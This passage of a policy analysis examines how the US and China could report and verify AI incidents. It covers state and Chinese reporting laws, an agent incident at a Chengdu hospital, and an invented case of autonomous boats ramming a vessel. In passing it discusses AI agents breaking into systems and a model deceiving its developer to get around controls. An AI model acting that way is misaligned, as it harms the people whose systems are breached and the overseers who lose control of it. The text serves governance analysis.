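California's law comes closest because it is about the developer's own models. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as deaths or injuries that follow from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Chengdu agent injured nobody, so the company would have to report it only if the deception clause applied. Lawyers could argue either way about Hugging Face, because the agents there were in a test, but it was a test of their hacking skills.

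Even when a developer reports to California, the federal government might not hear of it, because the law allows the state to forward reports but does not require it to. A warning to Beijing could therefore depend on whether a state official forwards the report.

The two countries also set very different reporting deadlines. If the Chengdu hospital counts as critical infrastructure and the incident is serious enough, it has an hour to report. The general Chinese thresholds include the leak of a million people's personal data or direct losses of 5 million yuan, so the theft of a few appointment records might not qualify. An American hospital that loses the health data of 500 or more patients has up to 60 days to tell the federal health department. In a serious case, Beijing would therefore tend to hear from a Chinese victim quickly, while Washington might wait longer to hear from American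 developers and victims.

It is harder to say how Beijing would learn about a Chinese agent that broke into an American hospital. The Chinese measures mainly concern damage to an operator's own network, so a company whose network was working normally might see no duty to report what its agent had done to the hospital. Chinese officials have informal ways of getting information from companies, but Washington could not rely on those methods or check whether they had worked.

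Other governments have the same gaps. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the internal research model that did most of the work at Hugging Face. An Australian government taskforce is examining weaknesses in that country's reporting laws. The Insider reports a preliminary view among officials that OpenAI probably broke no Australian law.

According to Information Age, OpenAI said in September that it would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. These deadlines are helpful, but OpenAI would decide when an incident was ready.

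A law that closed these gaps would have to avoid discouraging companies from looking for incidents. Every deadline in the table runs from about the time someone learns of the incident, so a company that never reviews its old records never faces a deadline. OpenAI found the Medicare case by reviewing its old records. A sensible law would require regular reviews and punish late reporting more heavily than the incident itself.

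### An invented case: a ramming at sea

The second invented case assumes a written agreement that the two governments have not yet made. Under it, an officer must approve any use of force by an AI system, except automatic defence against incoming weapons. Without such an agreement, Washington could cite only Bessent's account of what Xi accepted in Shenzhen.

An American uncrewed boat in the South China Sea turns towards a group of Chinese uncrewed boats. Four of them change course together within three seconds, then ram and sink it. Nobody is hurt. American officials suspect that no Chinese officer approved the ramming.

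The two armed forces would first have to prevent another collision, using defence channels. Their new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Some cases should go to both countries' leaders. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the leaders should hear quickly about an AI incident affecting nuclear command systems. The body would consider whether an officer had approved the ramming, which would take longer to settle.

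| Evidence | What it could show | Why it might not settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | No officer approved this particular turn | An officer could have approved the response in advance |
| Intercepted signals | No order reached the boats before they turned | The order could have come earlier, and citing the signals exposes the source |
| A recovered boat | Its software can attack without approval | The setting in use that day may have been different |
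| Earlier encounters | The boats always respond in the same way | Strict standing orders could produce the same pattern |
| A human source | What happened in the command post | American officials could not safely reveal it |
| Chinese command records | Who approved what, and when | China controls them and could alter them |

Fast reactions are weaker evidence than they seem. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI partly so that they can decide and act faster than an opponent. Their boats would therefore tend to react quickly whether or not an officer had approved the response beforehand. Suppose American analysts initially put the probability that nobody approved the ramming at 30 per cent. They think that boats without approval would react this fast 90 per cent of the time, and boats with advance approval 60 per cent of the time. After seeing the three-second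 reaction, they should raise their estimate to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

With these invented numbers, the most striking fact about the incident moves the estimate by only nine percentage points.

A satisfactory answer would include the rank of the officer who gave the approval, when he gave it and what it covered. American officials could compare this with what they had observed. For instance, if the officer had approved ramming any vessel that came within 200 metres, and the American boat was still two kilometres away, the explanation would fail. China could also demonstrate the approval step on a similar boat, though that would show only how the system worked on the day of the demonstration.

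Beijing would have good reason to avoid such a specific answer. It would be admitting that China had sunk an American vessel on purpose if it named an officer, or that China had broken the agreement if it said nobody had approved the ramming. Beijing would most likely reply that the boats acted lawfully and remained under human control at all times, which would avoid both admissions. Washington might do the same if the roles were reversed.

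The agreement could make a candid reply easier by treating a malfunction differently from a decision to let the system act alone. A government that promptly reported a malfunction, withdrew the affected boats and explained what it would change would not be in breach the first time. Governments would be tempted to call every deliberate attack a malfunction, but doing so would require them to take the affected boats out of service, and a second claim of the same kind would be much harder to believe.

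Without an admission, the question would probably stay open. Washington could not prove that no officer was involved, and Beijing might be unwilling to show that one was. The commissioners could still agree on a rule for future encounters, such as a minimum distance between uncrewed boats, which both navies can measure. That would reduce the danger without settling who, if anyone, gave the order.

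### How an outsider could judge the body

Most of this work would be private, so outsiders would need at least a yearly summary with dates and totals. They could look first at the time to first reply. In the Chengdu case, Washington took 14 days to answer Beijing's request for clarification. A short time would suggest that officials had access to the people with the facts, but a government could improve its figure by replying at once that it was looking into the matter. The summary should therefore count the days to the first reply that answers any part of the question. It should also list unanswered questions, because a government that answers three questions in two days each and ignores a fourth for 200 days would still have an average reply time of two days.

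The number of questions closed means little without the reason for closing each. As under SALT, a dispute may end only because the agreement allows the disputed activity. A high number could also mean that the two governments raise only easy questions. The ramming case might properly stay open for years, and the body would deserve less trust if it reported the case as resolved.

**Agreed procedures** are easier to observe, since the governments could publish most of them. But some procedures may cover only the format of documents, and some careful ones never get used. A better test is whether practice changes afterwards. If the commissioners adopt the five-day search, the next comparable question should be answered in about five days.

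A fall in repeat incidents would be the most welcome sign but perhaps also the most misleading, because companies might have stopped looking for incidents rather than made their agents safer. A rise could come from a review like the one that uncovered the Medicare case. Knowing who noticed each incident first would help explain the change. If victims found eight of last year's ten incidents and developers found eight of this year's ten, the companies are probably watching their agents better, even though the total is the same.

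Finally, outsiders could check whether the body holds **meetings in bad periods**. The crisis group's November meeting is weak evidence of this, because it took place between two friendly summits. The military hotline shows that a channel can exist on paper and get little use. Even after Beijing agreed in November 2023 to restore it, the two sides made limited use of it, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by UA.News. Delegations can also meet on schedule and just read out old statements. Outsiders might also wrongly conclude that talks had stopped, since two governments could keep talking during a quarrel without announcing it. The most convincing sign would be a useful warning that one government sent while it was refusing to hold other talks, though outsiders might not learn of it until years later.
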